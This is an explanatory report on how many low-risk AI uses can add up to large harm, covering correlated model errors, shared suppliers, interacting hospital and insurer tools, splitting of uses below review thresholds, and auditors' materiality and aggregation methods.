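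where *p* is each tool's error rate and *k* is the number of tools. If the tools share a fault, so that they all fail on the same people, only 0.5% of people get any refusal, but those people get 40 each. Among a million people, the results would look like this:

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People with at least one | about 182,000 | 5,000 |
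| People with all 40 | practically none | 5,000 |

Each tool's error rate is the same in both columns, and so is the sum. Someone wrongly refused once can usually try another bank, but after 40 wrongful refusals there are no banks left to try. For minor annoyances, such as an extra identity check, the independent case might be worse because it bothers more people. Deciding between the two cases requires knowing how harm grows with each further refusal and whether the tools tend to fail on the same people.

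*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. It covered 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong choices, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

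Two models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. So did two models that were both accurate, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An employer that switches from one leading model to a rival's may therefore gain less independence than it expects. The random-guessing baseline exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would pick the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

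They then simulated hiring by having the models rate 60 real resumes against job descriptions. Each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every employer had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%, because they would all have interviewed the same quarter.

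The worry behind this simulation is older than language models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which argued that employers can be worse off when they all rely on one algorithm. They also cite a 2023 paper by Connor Toups and colleagues, which reported that machine-learning systems already in use produced homogeneous outcomes.

It isn't clear how much of the 20% is harm. Some of those resumes may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case all 20 rejections were correct. Twenty human recruiters would also often agree about the same resumes, but the simulation doesn't include any for comparison. In another version of the simulation, each of 30 employers had one job to fill. Applicants who got a job did better on average when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. But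 sending out many applications helped less. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked at random. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

These outcomes are all simulated, and resume screening would be a high-risk use in the EU, so they don't show harm from low-tier uses. The correlation between models is still relevant to low-tier uses, though. Suppose the tool from the EU rules that reformats job applications drops the latest job from 1% of them. If the mistakes are random, someone who applies to 40 employers will probably lose the job from one application at most. If the tool always fails on a certain layout, an applicant who uses that layout will look unemployed to every employer that bought the tool.

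### Common cause

A shared fault also changes how bad a bad year can be for one organisation. Suppose a company has 200 low-tier uses, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $50,000. The expected loss is

200 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $100,000

whatever the connection between the failures. If they are independent, the company will usually see between zero and five of them in a year. Losing more than $500,000 would take at least eleven, and the chance of that is under one in 100,000. If all 200 uses run on one supplier's model and fail only when it fails, the company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year it loses $10 million. A manager who budgeted for the expected loss would be roughly right in the independent case, and ruinously wrong in the shared one.

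Real uses fall somewhere between. Statisticians describe the connection with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when all the uses fail together. For *n* uses with the same probability *p* and the same loss *h*, the standard deviation of the total, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is

h × √( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

With the company's figures, this is about $70,000 when ρ is 0 and $995,000 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.05, which would be hard to notice by comparing any two tools, raises it to about $233,000. The increase comes from the term (n − 1) × ρ, because a slight correlation that matters little between two uses has a large effect when it applies to every pair among 200.

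The evidence for this mechanism is more about dependence than losses. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks rely heavily on outside suppliers for AI models and specialised platforms. He thought this reliance was broader and larger in scale than their reliance on conventional service providers, and closer to their dependence on cloud computing.

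Hsu also gives an example from before AI of risk building up unnoticed under a low-risk label. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated all debt with the top credit rating, AAA, as low-risk, whether it was a sound company's bond or a complicated security assembled from mortgages. Hsu argues that grouping them together contributed significantly to the 2008 crisis. Many of the mortgage securities depended on American house prices, so investors who held a hundred of them were much less diversified than they appeared.

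A company can't always identify a common cause from the supplier names in its inventory. Kim and colleagues compared several models, including one from Google and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and in 99.87% of those cases they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Identical mistakes at that rate are hard to explain unless the models share something substantial, although the test could not show what. A bank that bought one as its main tool and the other as a backup would in effect be relying on a single supplier, even though its inventory listed two.

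A check can also fail for the same reason as the tool it checks. Many organisations would be comfortable leaving a tool in a low tier if a second AI reviewed its output. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Suppose a tool makes errors in 2% of a million documents, or 20,000. A reviewer that misses 10% of these errors lets 2,000 through, while one that misses 60% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the tool lets 12,000 through.

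### Interaction between users

In the examples so far, a tool does the same damage regardless of what other organisations do. Sometimes, though, one organisation's choices change the effect of another's tool. American hospitals and health insurers, for example, now use AI on opposite sides of the same bills, so the harm from a hospital's tool depends partly on how the insurer responds.

Two sensible decisions can produce a bad total. In an invented example, a hospital can buy a coding tool for $1 million a year, and an insurer can buy a claims-review tool for the same price. If only one side buys a tool, it gains $4 million at the other's expense. If both do, those gains cancel out, but each side spends $1.5 million more on disputed claims.

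| Who uses a tool | Hospital | Insurer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital only | +$3 million | −$4 million | −$1 million |
| Insurer only | −$4 million | +$3 million | −$1 million |
| Both | −$2.5 million | −$2.5 million | −$5 million |

Each side is better off with a tool whatever the other does, so both buy one, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Assessing the tools separately would also understate the total cost. Each costs the system $1 million when used alone, or $2 million for the two, but using both adds another $3 million. An assessor checking 40 uses for such effects would have 780 pairs to consider, before getting to groups of three.

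Minor AI uses may be adding up in this way in health care administration. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), from the nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute, draws on a discussion the institute held in January 2026 with leaders from health systems, insurers, developers, investment firms and federal agencies. According to the summary of the findings in Pennic's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), AI was easing the administrative burden on individual organisations but was not lowering costs across the system and might be raising them. Organisations were submitting more requests for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment), their bills were growing more complex, and each one involved more back-and-forth.

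Insurers have begun to respond with automatic cuts. Digital Health Insights reports that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna started reducing many claims for mid- and high-level visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. The hospital association complains that such reductions push providers into burdensome appeals to get paid for care that patients needed. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in denied claims among physicians with scribes, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's change.

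Nobody in these accounts measured the total, and a workshop of executives is weak evidence for the direction of the effect, although the participants had seen the disputes from both sides. Interaction can also make the total smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If an insurer recovers half of what the hospitals' tools add, adding up the hospitals' gains will overstate the cost to patients and employers, even after allowing for the appeals.

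### Growth and splitting

A tool can also become too important for its risk tier after it has been classified. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that use of one AI scribe rose from 2.7% of outpatient consultations in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025, with more than 2.33 million consultations in total. The evaluation covers adoption and efficiency and reports no build-up of harm. But if the scribe's error rate and the harm per error had stayed the same, the expected harm would have grown more than elevenfold. At that pace, a tool's use grows at least sixfold between yearly reviews.

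In symbols, if expected harm starts at *H* and grows by a fraction *g* each month, it crosses a limit *L* after

ln(L / H) ÷ ln(1 + g)

months. A tool that begins at a tenth of the limit and grows by 17% a month would cross it in about 15 months. An assessor could make this calculation on the day of classification, and set the date of the next review by it.

An AI tool's uses can grow in function as well as in volume. The *Policy brief* on ambient scribes and the "coding arms race" describes how vendors first sold scribes as a remedy for burnout, and increasingly sell them as a way to raise revenue through more intensive coding. A hospital that approved a scribe for taking notes could find after a few updates that it was running a billing tool. Hsu makes a similar point about outdated categories. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks and supervisors sorted deposits into categories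 such as retail and wholesale, but when customers lost confidence, the important distinction was between insured and uninsured deposits.

Serious harm can also escape review when a company splits a use that belongs in a higher tier into pieces that don't. Suppose a company reviews any use with an expected yearly harm above $1 million. A use at $3 million gets a review. If the company registers it as four uses at $750,000 each, none of them gets a review, though the total is still $3 million. This can happen without bad faith. If four regional offices each buy the same chatbot on their own budgets, they will produce four accurate entries.

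Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that organisations will fragment, modularise or rebrand high-risk systems to stay under the thresholds, because duties increase with the assessed risk. Paz regards this behaviour as rational rather than pathological. The paper offers no data on how often it happens, but the incentive is real, and the European Commission evidently took it seriously enough to draft a rule that treats several systems as one when they shape the same decision.

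Paz goes further and argues that refining risk assessment cannot fix the problem, because harm emerges from the behaviour of a whole system and is not an attribute of its parts. That seems true of the hospitals and insurers but not of splitting. The harm from the four chatbots is the sum of attributes of each one, so someone with a list of them could work it out quickly.

### What a better score could catch

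By scoring each use more carefully, an assessor could catch growth, and could also catch small harms adding up when a single tool causes most of the harm. The assessor would have to include volume in the score and recalculate it as volume changed. Google could do this for AI Overviews using its own search records. A hospital could do it for its scribe, but at $1.30 a visit the result might still be small, since the large totals are for insurers with millions of members.

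Better scores would not be enough when the harm comes from many different tools. Each tool's low rating can be correct while the total harm is still large, as with the farms on Black and Baldwin's river, so someone has to add up the harm. Splitting also calls for addition, but someone must first work out which entries are pieces of the same thing.

An accurate sum of accurate scores can mislead when AI uses repeatedly affect the same people or can fail from the same cause. The sum was 200,000 refusals whether they fell on 182,000 people or 5,000, and the expected loss was $100,000 whether the worst plausible year cost $500,000 or $10 million. Each score could list the tool's supplier and the people it affects, which would make overlaps easier to find, but how much an overlap matters depends on how many other uses share it.

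Interaction is the hardest to see from inside one organisation, because it depends on what others are doing. In the invented example, a hospital that assessed its coding tool before the insurer bought one would have recorded a gain of $3 million.

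## How do auditors set limits that allow for many small errors?

Before looking for errors, an auditor decides how large a total error the financial statements could contain without misleading their readers. The auditor then uses that total to set lower limits for separate accounts and for single errors. Assessors applying AI risk tiers start with the single use and usually don't go on to consider the total risk across uses.

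### Overall materiality

Overall materiality is the auditor's estimate of the smallest total error that would matter to a reasonable reader. A rule of thumb sets it at 5% of pre-tax profit, so a company that earns $50 million before tax gets a limit of $2.5 million. The rule works badly for a company that barely breaks even. If profit is $1 million on revenue of $500 million, the limit is $50,000, and the auditor has to look for errors as small as 0.01% of revenue.

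Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, examined the limits that auditors chose. They used figures that audit firms gave to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, during its inspections. The limits were related to income, revenue and assets, and the importance of each varied with the client, including its financial performance. The auditors therefore did not seem to be simply applying a rule such as 5% of pre-tax income. This is consistent with auditors turning to revenue or assets when profit is close to zero.

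Choudhary and colleagues also worked out a normal range for the limit and located each auditor's choice within it. They found that looser limits, those near the top of the range, were associated with fewer audit hours, lower fees and smaller corrections proposed by the auditor. In extreme cases, looser limits were also associated with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

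Auditors with looser limits may propose smaller corrections because they search less thoroughly, or because they set looser limits for clients whose books are in good order. The restatements support the first explanation, at least at the extreme, since books in good order shouldn't need correcting later. These are associations, though, so the looser limits may not have caused the restatements. An organisation that sets its own threshold between AI risk tiers faces a similar temptation to set it high, because a higher threshold means less work now and fewer problems found.

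### Performance materiality

Suppose the auditor of the $50 million company tested each account only closely enough to catch an error of $2.5 million. The company could have overstated its receivables by $2 million and its inventory by $1.5 million, and the audit might miss both. Profit would then be wrong by $3.5 million.

The auditor therefore plans the tests around a lower working limit, called performance materiality. Fieldguide, an audit-software company, compares limits of 50% and 75% of overall materiality, which would be $1.25 million and $1.875 million here. The 50% limit requires larger samples and testing at more locations. The audit is cheaper at 75%, but only $625,000 then remains for errors that the auditor misses or management doesn't correct. Fieldguide considers the higher percentage defensible for a long-standing audit client with effective controls and few past adjustments.

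Performance materiality makes a material total less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even with a working limit of $1.875 million, two accounts could each contain an undetected error of $1.5 million. The auditor relies on few accounts having errors that close to the limit, and on those errors not all being in the same direction.

The same reasoning applies to errors the auditor has already found. Under *AS 2810*, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, a total near the limit is already a problem because undetected errors could push it over.

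### The clearly trivial floor

Auditors don't have to record every error. The PCAOB lets them set an amount below which errors are "clearly trivial". The amount must be low enough that errors below it would be immaterial even when combined with other errors, after allowing for undetected ones. Clearly trivial errors must also be inconsequential in their nature and circumstances as well as their size. If there is any doubt, the auditor must treat the error as not trivial.

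The PCAOB gives no formula, but its rule implies a check. Let *M* be overall materiality, *f* the floor, and *n* the number of errors below the floor that the accounts might contain. Let *R* be the larger errors that the auditor expects to remain uncorrected, and *U* an allowance for undetected ones. In the worst case, every ignored error is just under the floor and they all point the same way, so the auditor needs

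n × f + R + U < M

*R* and *U* are guesses at the planning stage, so in practice *n* × *f* must stay well below *M*.

Suppose the auditor of the same company allows $0.8 million for *R* and $1.2 million for *U*. That leaves $0.5 million of the $2.5 million for trivial errors. If there might be 50 of them, the floor can't be higher than $10,000. A floor of $125,000 is only 5% of the overall limit, but four errors of that size would use up the whole $0.5 million.

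An auditor could defend a somewhat higher floor than the worst case allows, because most errors below the floor will be well below it, and some will overstate profit while others understate it. Estimating *n* is harder because nobody has counted the unrecorded errors, so the auditor has to judge from the number of transactions and the quality of the client's systems. A billing system fault that adds only $3 to each invoice adds $3 million across a million invoices, which is more than the overall limit. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors not to assume that any error is isolated.

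Auditors therefore judge separately whether an error is material and whether it is too small to record. The PCAOB says that "clearly trivial" is "not another expression for 'not material'". In the example, an error of $300,000 may be immaterial on its own, but the auditor still has to record it and count it with the others. Only an error below $10,000 can go unrecorded.

The EU's AI Act has no such middle category for most minor uses. A system that falls outside the Annex I and Annex III tests, even narrowly, needs no registration entry, so the threshold for being classed as high-risk is also the threshold for being recorded. American bank guidance is closer to what auditors do, since banks may still need to identify and monitor the models they call immaterial. An AI inventory could also leave out the smallest uses, but its cutoff would need to be far below the threshold for full review.

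### Dividing a limit among many components

A large company's accounts often combine figures from dozens of subsidiaries, branches and other units, known as components. The group auditor is responsible for the opinion on the combined accounts, but other auditors may examine the components. Each of those auditors needs a limit on errors to work to.

Every component can pass its audit and the group's accounts can still be wrong. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) calls this aggregation risk. Its *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, defines it as the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole. The group auditor must set a performance materiality for component work that reduces this probability to an appropriately low level.

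A group might have 25 equal components and an error limit of $10 million. If the group auditor gives each component the full $10 million limit, errors could total $250 million while all 25 component auditors truthfully report that they found nothing over the limit. In practice, the group auditor would usually start from the group's performance materiality, which is lower, but the arithmetic is the same.

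Dividing by 25 gives each component a limit of $0.4 million. This is safe even if every component overstates its profit by the full amount, because the errors would total exactly $10 million. But if sample sizes are inversely proportional to the limit, a limit of $0.4 million takes five times as much testing as a limit of $2 million.

The $2 million comes from dividing $10 million by 5, the square root of the number of components (25). This rule assumes that the errors are independent and centred on zero, so a component is as likely to understate its profit as to overstate it. Such errors partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of components. If each component's remaining error follows a bell curve and lies within $2 million of zero 95% of the time, the total for all 25 lies within $10 million of zero 95% of the time.

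Small departures from these assumptions greatly increase the chance of exceeding the group limit. Suppose the components overstate profit by $0.3 million on average, perhaps because their managers share a bonus target. The expected total is then $7.5 million, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises from 5% to about 31%. If the errors centre on zero but have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the chance is about 19%. In the worst case, every component is at its limit in the same direction, and the group's accounts are wrong by $50 million.

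An auditor who could estimate the correlation, ρ, could set a limit between the two extremes. For *n* components and a group limit *M*, the formula for the spread of correlated losses leads to a component limit of

M ÷ √( n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

| How the auditor sets the limit | Limit for each component | Total of the 25 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full group limit for each | $10 million | $250 million |
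| Square root (ρ = 0) | $2 million | $50 million |
| ρ = 0.05 | $1.35 million | $34 million |
| ρ = 0.2 | $0.83 million | $21 million |
| Division by 25 (ρ = 1) | $0.4 million | $10 million |

The formula still assumes that errors centre on zero, so it doesn't protect against bias. The same assumption makes the square-root rule unsuitable for most AI harms. An overstatement in one subsidiary can offset an understatement in another, but wrongful refusals by different banks' AI tools don't offset each other. Such harms add up in proportion to the number of uses, so simple division is the better guide.

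Auditors are unlikely to have a measured correlation for a group's subsidiaries, so they rely on judgment. *Auditing groups* (2025), by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists factors they should consider, including the number of components, the errors found in past audits, and how widely the large account balances are spread across the group. More components mean a higher aggregation risk and therefore a lower limit for each.

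A worked example from Ciferi, an auditing blog, shows how generous such judgments can be. An invented Dutch group has four subsidiaries and an overall limit of €1.8 million, but the subsidiaries' limits add up to €3.78 million. Plain division would have kept the total to €1.8 million, and even the square-root rule would have kept it to €3.6 million. Ciferi compares the total with the group limit and says the auditor must explain why actual errors should fall well below the maximum, though it adds that most audit files skip this part.

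Commenters on the draft of the revised ISA 600 asked for more help setting component limits. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022), a staff explanation of the board's decisions, says the board declined to put worked examples in the standard, partly because readers might think it was endorsing a particular method. The board also added a statement that setting the limit is not a simple mechanical calculation.

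A group auditor has a limit for total error and must consider it when setting the limit for component work, though no method is prescribed for doing so. The US bank guidance on aggregate model risk has no limit for the total.

### The end of the "significant component"

Group auditors used to have a system much like risk tiers. According to ICAEW, many of them sorted a group's components mainly by size under the previous edition of ISA 600. A component above a certain percentage of the group's assets or revenue got a full audit. A smaller one might get only limited procedures or an analytical review, in which the auditor checks whether the figures look plausible, for example by comparing them with last year's.

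Ciferi says the threshold for a significant component was often 15% of group revenue. In the group with 25 equal components, each contributes 4%, so an auditor who relied on that threshold alone would have found no significant components and audited the entire group lightly.

In April 2022, the IAASB published a revised standard that no longer separates significant components from other components. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023. Group auditors now start from the risks of material error in the combined accounts and decide what work would address them, who should do it, and at which components.

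According to IAASB staff, the board made the change partly so that group audits would follow the same risk-based approach as other audits. It also wanted auditors to think about what evidence they needed, instead of automatically ordering "an audit" of a component. That evidence could come from testing one risky account at a small subsidiary, or from testing a process centrally for the whole group.

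The auditor can also define components differently from the company's legal structure. If 25 subsidiaries use the same payroll system, it may make sense to combine them and test the system once. An organisation could likewise examine all the AI uses that depend on one supplier's model together, even if they belong to different departments.

Respondents to the 2020 draft pointed out more directly that a group may have many components that are insignificant individually but significant together, and they asked for clearer guidance. The board expanded its guidance on the problem and replaced the phrase "individually financially insignificant" with a description of components that are individually immaterial but material in the aggregate.

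One option in that guidance is a substantive analytical procedure, a more rigorous kind of plausibility check that the auditor uses as evidence. For a chain of 400 shops, an auditor might predict each shop's sales from its floor area and past results, then investigate the shops that differ most from the prediction. This tests all 400 shops without a full audit of each. The method is weaker when the same fault affects every shop, because then none stands out. The auditor would then need an outside benchmark, such as the cash that reached the bank.

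The case for copying the revision in AI rules is narrow. The IAASB did not cite repeated cases of small components adding up to material errors as a reason for dropping the old categories. Respondents broadly supported the new approach, but some thought a focus on significant components would still suit certain groups. Others warned that auditors working from the centre could overlook risks that someone familiar with the local business would notice.

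Under the revision, the group auditor still chooses where to work and doesn't have to audit every component thoroughly. ICAEW notes that some components previously classed as significant may need less attention than before. By analogy, an organisation could keep a low-scrutiny tier for AI and still ask whether the uses in it together create a risk.

The comparison also depends on how a scheme sorts AI uses. The complaint about auditors was that they sorted subsidiaries by size, and revenue is a crude measure of a subsidiary's risk. That complaint doesn't carry over to the EU's test of intended purpose, which at least considers the kind of harm a system might do. It fits better where exposure largely determines the tier, as it does for American banks' models. In either case, it is worth copying the IAASB's starting point, which is to look at the whole first and then decide which parts need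 work.

### What French inspectors found

Audit inspections provide some evidence on how well auditors handle components, but one quotable figure is wrong. Ciferi, citing the French audit regulator, the Haute autorité de l'audit (H2A), reports that in 2023 French inspectors reviewed 145 group audits and found deficiencies in the component work in 57% of them.

H2A's *Synthèse du programme de contrôle 2023* (2024) contains both numbers, but they cover different years and different sets of audits. The 57% is the 2022 deficiency rate under the French standard on group audits at firms that audit "public-interest entities" such as listed companies, banks and insurers. The 2023 rate was 65%. The 145 is the number of audits of all kinds, not just group audits, that inspectors examined at such firms in 2023. The two figures may have been joined because 57% of those 145 audits happened to be of large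 companies.

| Firms inspected | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that audit public-interest entities | 57% | 65% | 66% |
| Other firms | 26% | 38% | 35% |

The 2024 rates come from H2A's *Synthèse du programme de contrôle 2024*. The regulator also counted individual checks separately at the first group of firms, and found deficiencies in 61% of the checks against the group standard. So the correct figures are, if anything, worse than the one Ciferi quoted.

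H2A selects French audits according to risk and warns against extrapolating its results to those it did not inspect. It also urges caution in comparing years, because the firms and audits inspected differ. The apparent rise from 57% to 66% could therefore reflect which audits the inspectors chose.

The rates also aren't a test of the revised ISA 600. *NEP 600*, a document from the national auditors' institute (CNCC), describes the French standard as an adaptation of ISA 600 that the government approved in 2011. H2A reports in its 2025 annual report that it has since revised that standard.

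Most of the faults concerned large subsidiaries, where group auditors had often gathered too little evidence to judge other auditors' work. In 2024 the inspectors also criticised the treatment of smaller subsidiaries. They faulted 14 of 20 audits of listed companies, and in 6 of those 14 the H2A report describes inadequate analytical work on entities classed as "not important". The auditors had not looked closely enough at changes in each entity's contribution to the group's figures, or at whether its accounts were consistent. H2A was judging the auditors' work, so it gives no total for any errors those light checks missed.

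## How do auditors add up the errors and weaknesses they find?

During an audit, the auditor keeps a list of errors and at the end judges whether those still uncorrected are material. The PCAOB's AS 2810 sets the rules for this list, and the SEC staff's SAB 99 adds rules on combining and offsetting errors. Together they cover much of what the AI schemes leave open: which items to include, how to combine them, and what to do when the total gets large.

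### What goes on the list

The auditor records every error that isn't clearly trivial, including errors far too small to matter alone. In December 2026, the PCAOB's staff published guidance on errors that exceed the dollar limit an auditor sets for trivial errors. *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements* (Jha, 2026) reports that the staff think some of these errors may still be clearly trivial because of their size, nature and circumstances. The staff did not change the standard or broaden the definition of "clearly trivial", and they stressed that auditors should document their conclusions and reassess their approach during the audit.

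Leaving out errors above the floor makes the worst case harder to calculate. The company in the earlier examples has overall materiality of $2.5 million and a floor of $10,000, and its auditor had set aside $0.5 million for as many as 50 unrecorded errors. If the auditor also left out 20 errors of $30,000 each, those alone would come to $0.6 million. The definition of "clearly trivial" should prevent this, because it requires such errors to be inconsequential in aggregate too, but the auditor would need some tally of the omitted errors to apply it.

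The list must also include errors that nobody has seen. The PCAOB requires the auditor's best estimate of the total error in the accounts tested, "not just the amount of misstatements specifically identified". When the auditor has tested a sample, this means projecting the result onto everything the sample represents. One simple method is

projected error = (error found in the sample ÷ value of the sample) × value of the population

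Suppose the company's customers owe it $120 million. The auditor checks 150 invoices worth $3 million and finds three that are too high by a total of $18,000. That is 0.6% of the sample, so the auditor projects an error of $720,000 across the full $120 million. If management corrects only those three invoices, $702,000 remains on the auditor's list of uncorrected errors.

The projection is rough. Three wrong invoices in a random sample of 150 is 2%, but the rate among all the invoices could plausibly be anything from about 0.4% to 6%. An auditor who needs a more precise estimate has to test more invoices. Still, $720,000 is a much better estimate than $18,000, which would be right only if the sample contained every wrong invoice.

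An AI incident log usually contains only the errors that somebody noticed. If a company checks 200 of the 50,000 meeting summaries its assistant wrote last year and finds four seriously wrong, the number to include in its error total is about 1,000.

Auditors need a different rule for estimates, because nobody knows the true figure. For example, the evidence might support any estimate of a company's future warranty costs between $4 million and $5 million. If the company books $3.7 million, the auditor records an error of $0.3 million, the distance to the nearest reasonable figure. If it books $4.1 million, the auditor ordinarily records no error, even if he or she thinks $4.5 million is more likely.

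### Finding the cause

Auditors cannot assume that an error is isolated, so they have to consider what it suggests about the rest of the accounts. Deloitte's teaching case *Evaluation of Misstatements* (2025) illustrates this with an invented company, Sven's Security. Materiality is $800,000. By testing samples, the auditors find that the company has understated this year's revenue by $400,000 and overstated the previous year's accounts payable, the bills it owes, by $275,000.

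The revenue error came from a temporary worker who recorded income from a contract when the cash arrived instead of when the company earned it. The error might not have been isolated, even though the worker was inexperienced and the contract unusual. The same worker could have handled other contracts, and the company had other high-profile clients who paid in the same way. Management therefore re-examined the revenue from those clients. It also re-examined accounts payable, where a clerk had entered a bill that the company had already accounted for. The auditors evaluated management's analysis, did further tests, and found no more errors.

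The auditors had good reason to treat the two errors as the whole problem only after doing this. If an AI tool misread one form, the equivalent would be to identify which feature of the form caused the error, then search for other forms with that feature, including those that other departments process with the same tool.

### Asking for corrections

The auditor must report the errors on the list to management in time for management to correct them. If management re-examines an account and corrects it, the auditor checks that management has recorded the corrections properly and looks for remaining errors.

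Management may leave an immaterial error uncorrected, but not in every case. US law separately requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and the SEC staff note that an immaterial error can break this rule. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the cost of the correction. Harold Williams, then chairman of the SEC, said in 1981 that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". The staff think a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves an error that it could correct at little cost and with little delay. An organisation could adopt the same rule for its low-tier AI uses and fix any known fault that is cheap to fix.

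Auditors also have to notice which errors management chooses to correct. If five errors overstate profit and five understate it, and management corrects only those that understate it, the accounts may end up less accurate than before. The PCAOB lists selective correction as a form of management bias and requires the auditor to find out why management refused to correct the others.

### Judging each error, then every total

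The auditor judges each remaining error alone, then in combination with the others. Suppose the $50 million company has four uncorrected errors, shown here in millions of dollars:

| Uncorrected error | Effect on revenue | Effect on expenses | Effect on pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's consulting fees booked in December | +1.1 | 0 | +1.1 |
| Repairs recorded as new equipment | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
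| Projected invoice errors | +0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Provision for legal claims set too high | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.9 |

No single error reaches the materiality limit of $2.5 million, and neither does any total of the errors found. But the company has overstated its profit by $1.9 million, and the auditor had allowed another $1.2 million for undetected errors, which would bring the total to $3.1 million. When the accumulated errors approach the limit, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider changing the audit plan. If the risk that undetected errors push the total over the limit is too high, the auditor must either do more testing or make sure that management has corrected enough errors to reduce it. The PCAOB gives no percentage at which a total "approaches" the limit.

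More testing might show that the allowance of $1.2 million was too high, or it might uncover more errors. Correcting known errors has a more certain effect. If management fixed the consulting fees and the repairs, only the invoice errors and the legal provision would remain, and together they would overstate profit by $0.2 million.

Auditors need several totals from one list of errors. The SEC staff want them to add up all the errors affecting each subtotal and total in the financial statements, because a reader may rely on any of those figures. In the staff's example, an error in inventory, the goods a company holds for sale, might barely affect profit yet change the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts enough to put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

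A single total for AI harm could likewise hide a bad subtotal, such as wrongful refusals that repeatedly affect the same few people. A team would notice this concentration if it added up the refusals for each affected group as well as overall.

Auditors must also consider patterns in figures that contain no errors. Suppose a company makes ten estimates, each within the reasonable range but $200,000 more favourable to profit than the figure the evidence best supports. None of them goes on the list of errors, but together they raise profit by $2 million. The PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate whether such a pattern indicates bias. If it does, the auditor must consider its effect together with the uncorrected errors, which in this example could raise the total from $1.9 million to $3.9 million.

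This is perhaps the closest audit doctrine comes to the problem of AI risk tiers. A reviewer could examine each of the ten estimates with care, correctly approve them all, and still miss the $2 million. The remedy is to check separately whether the approved estimates lean in the same direction. An AI risk team could likewise check whether it gave every borderline use the lower rating.

### Limits on netting

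In the table, the legal provision reduces the total error in profit from $2.4 million to $1.9 million. Auditors call this netting, and the SEC staff restrict it in two ways.

One restriction is that the auditor judges each error alone before combining it with others, so an error that is already material can't disappear into a total. The staff's example is a company that materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount. Profit is correct, but the accounts are still materially misleading. In an invented example, a company has revenue of $470 million in each of two consecutive years, but adds $30 million of false sales and $30 million of false costs to the second. Its profit doesn't change, but investors see sales growing by 6% when they aren't growing.

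The staff also urge particular care when offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in an amount that can be measured exactly. The consulting fees are $1.1 million too high because of when the consultants did the work, and anybody can check those dates. The $0.5 million error in the legal provision depends on what courts will decide. If the company loses a case it expected to win, the provision might prove about right, and the offset would be gone. An auditor who accepted the offset would put the known errors $0.6 million below the limit, but without it they are only $0.1 million below.

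Late in the audit, after the auditor reports errors that overstate profit, management may also find other entries that bring profit back up to where it was. Even if these entries are correct, the PCAOB requires the auditor to ask why nobody found the errors they correct earlier, consider what this implies about management's integrity, and do more work as necessary to address the risk of further undetected errors.

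Auditors can still net errors that affect the same number. If a company overstates one customer's debt by $40,000 and understates another's by $30,000, total receivables are wrong by only $10,000, and a reader who relies on that total is barely misled. Savings from an AI scheduling tool and lost applications from an AI document tool don't affect the same number, or usually the same people. If a risk team subtracted one from the other, that would be closer to the revenue and expenses example.

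### Errors that build up over years

The list so far covers one year, but some errors stay in the accounts after the year ends, and an annual review that counts only new errors can miss them. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), or SAB 108, gives the example of a company that has recorded $20 too much expense every year for five years. Each year's error also adds $20 to a liability that the company doesn't owe, so by the end of the fifth year the false liability is $100. The company judged the error immaterial in each of the first four years, and in the fifth it again counts only that year's $20.

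Companies had two common ways to measure such an error:

- The rollover method counts the part of the error that arose in this year's income statement, which is $20.
- The iron curtain method counts everything needed to correct the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100, regardless of when it arose.

Suppose an error of $50 or more would be material. Under the rollover method, the company could add $20 a year indefinitely without reaching the limit. Under the iron curtain method, it would cross the limit in the third year, when the liability reached $60.

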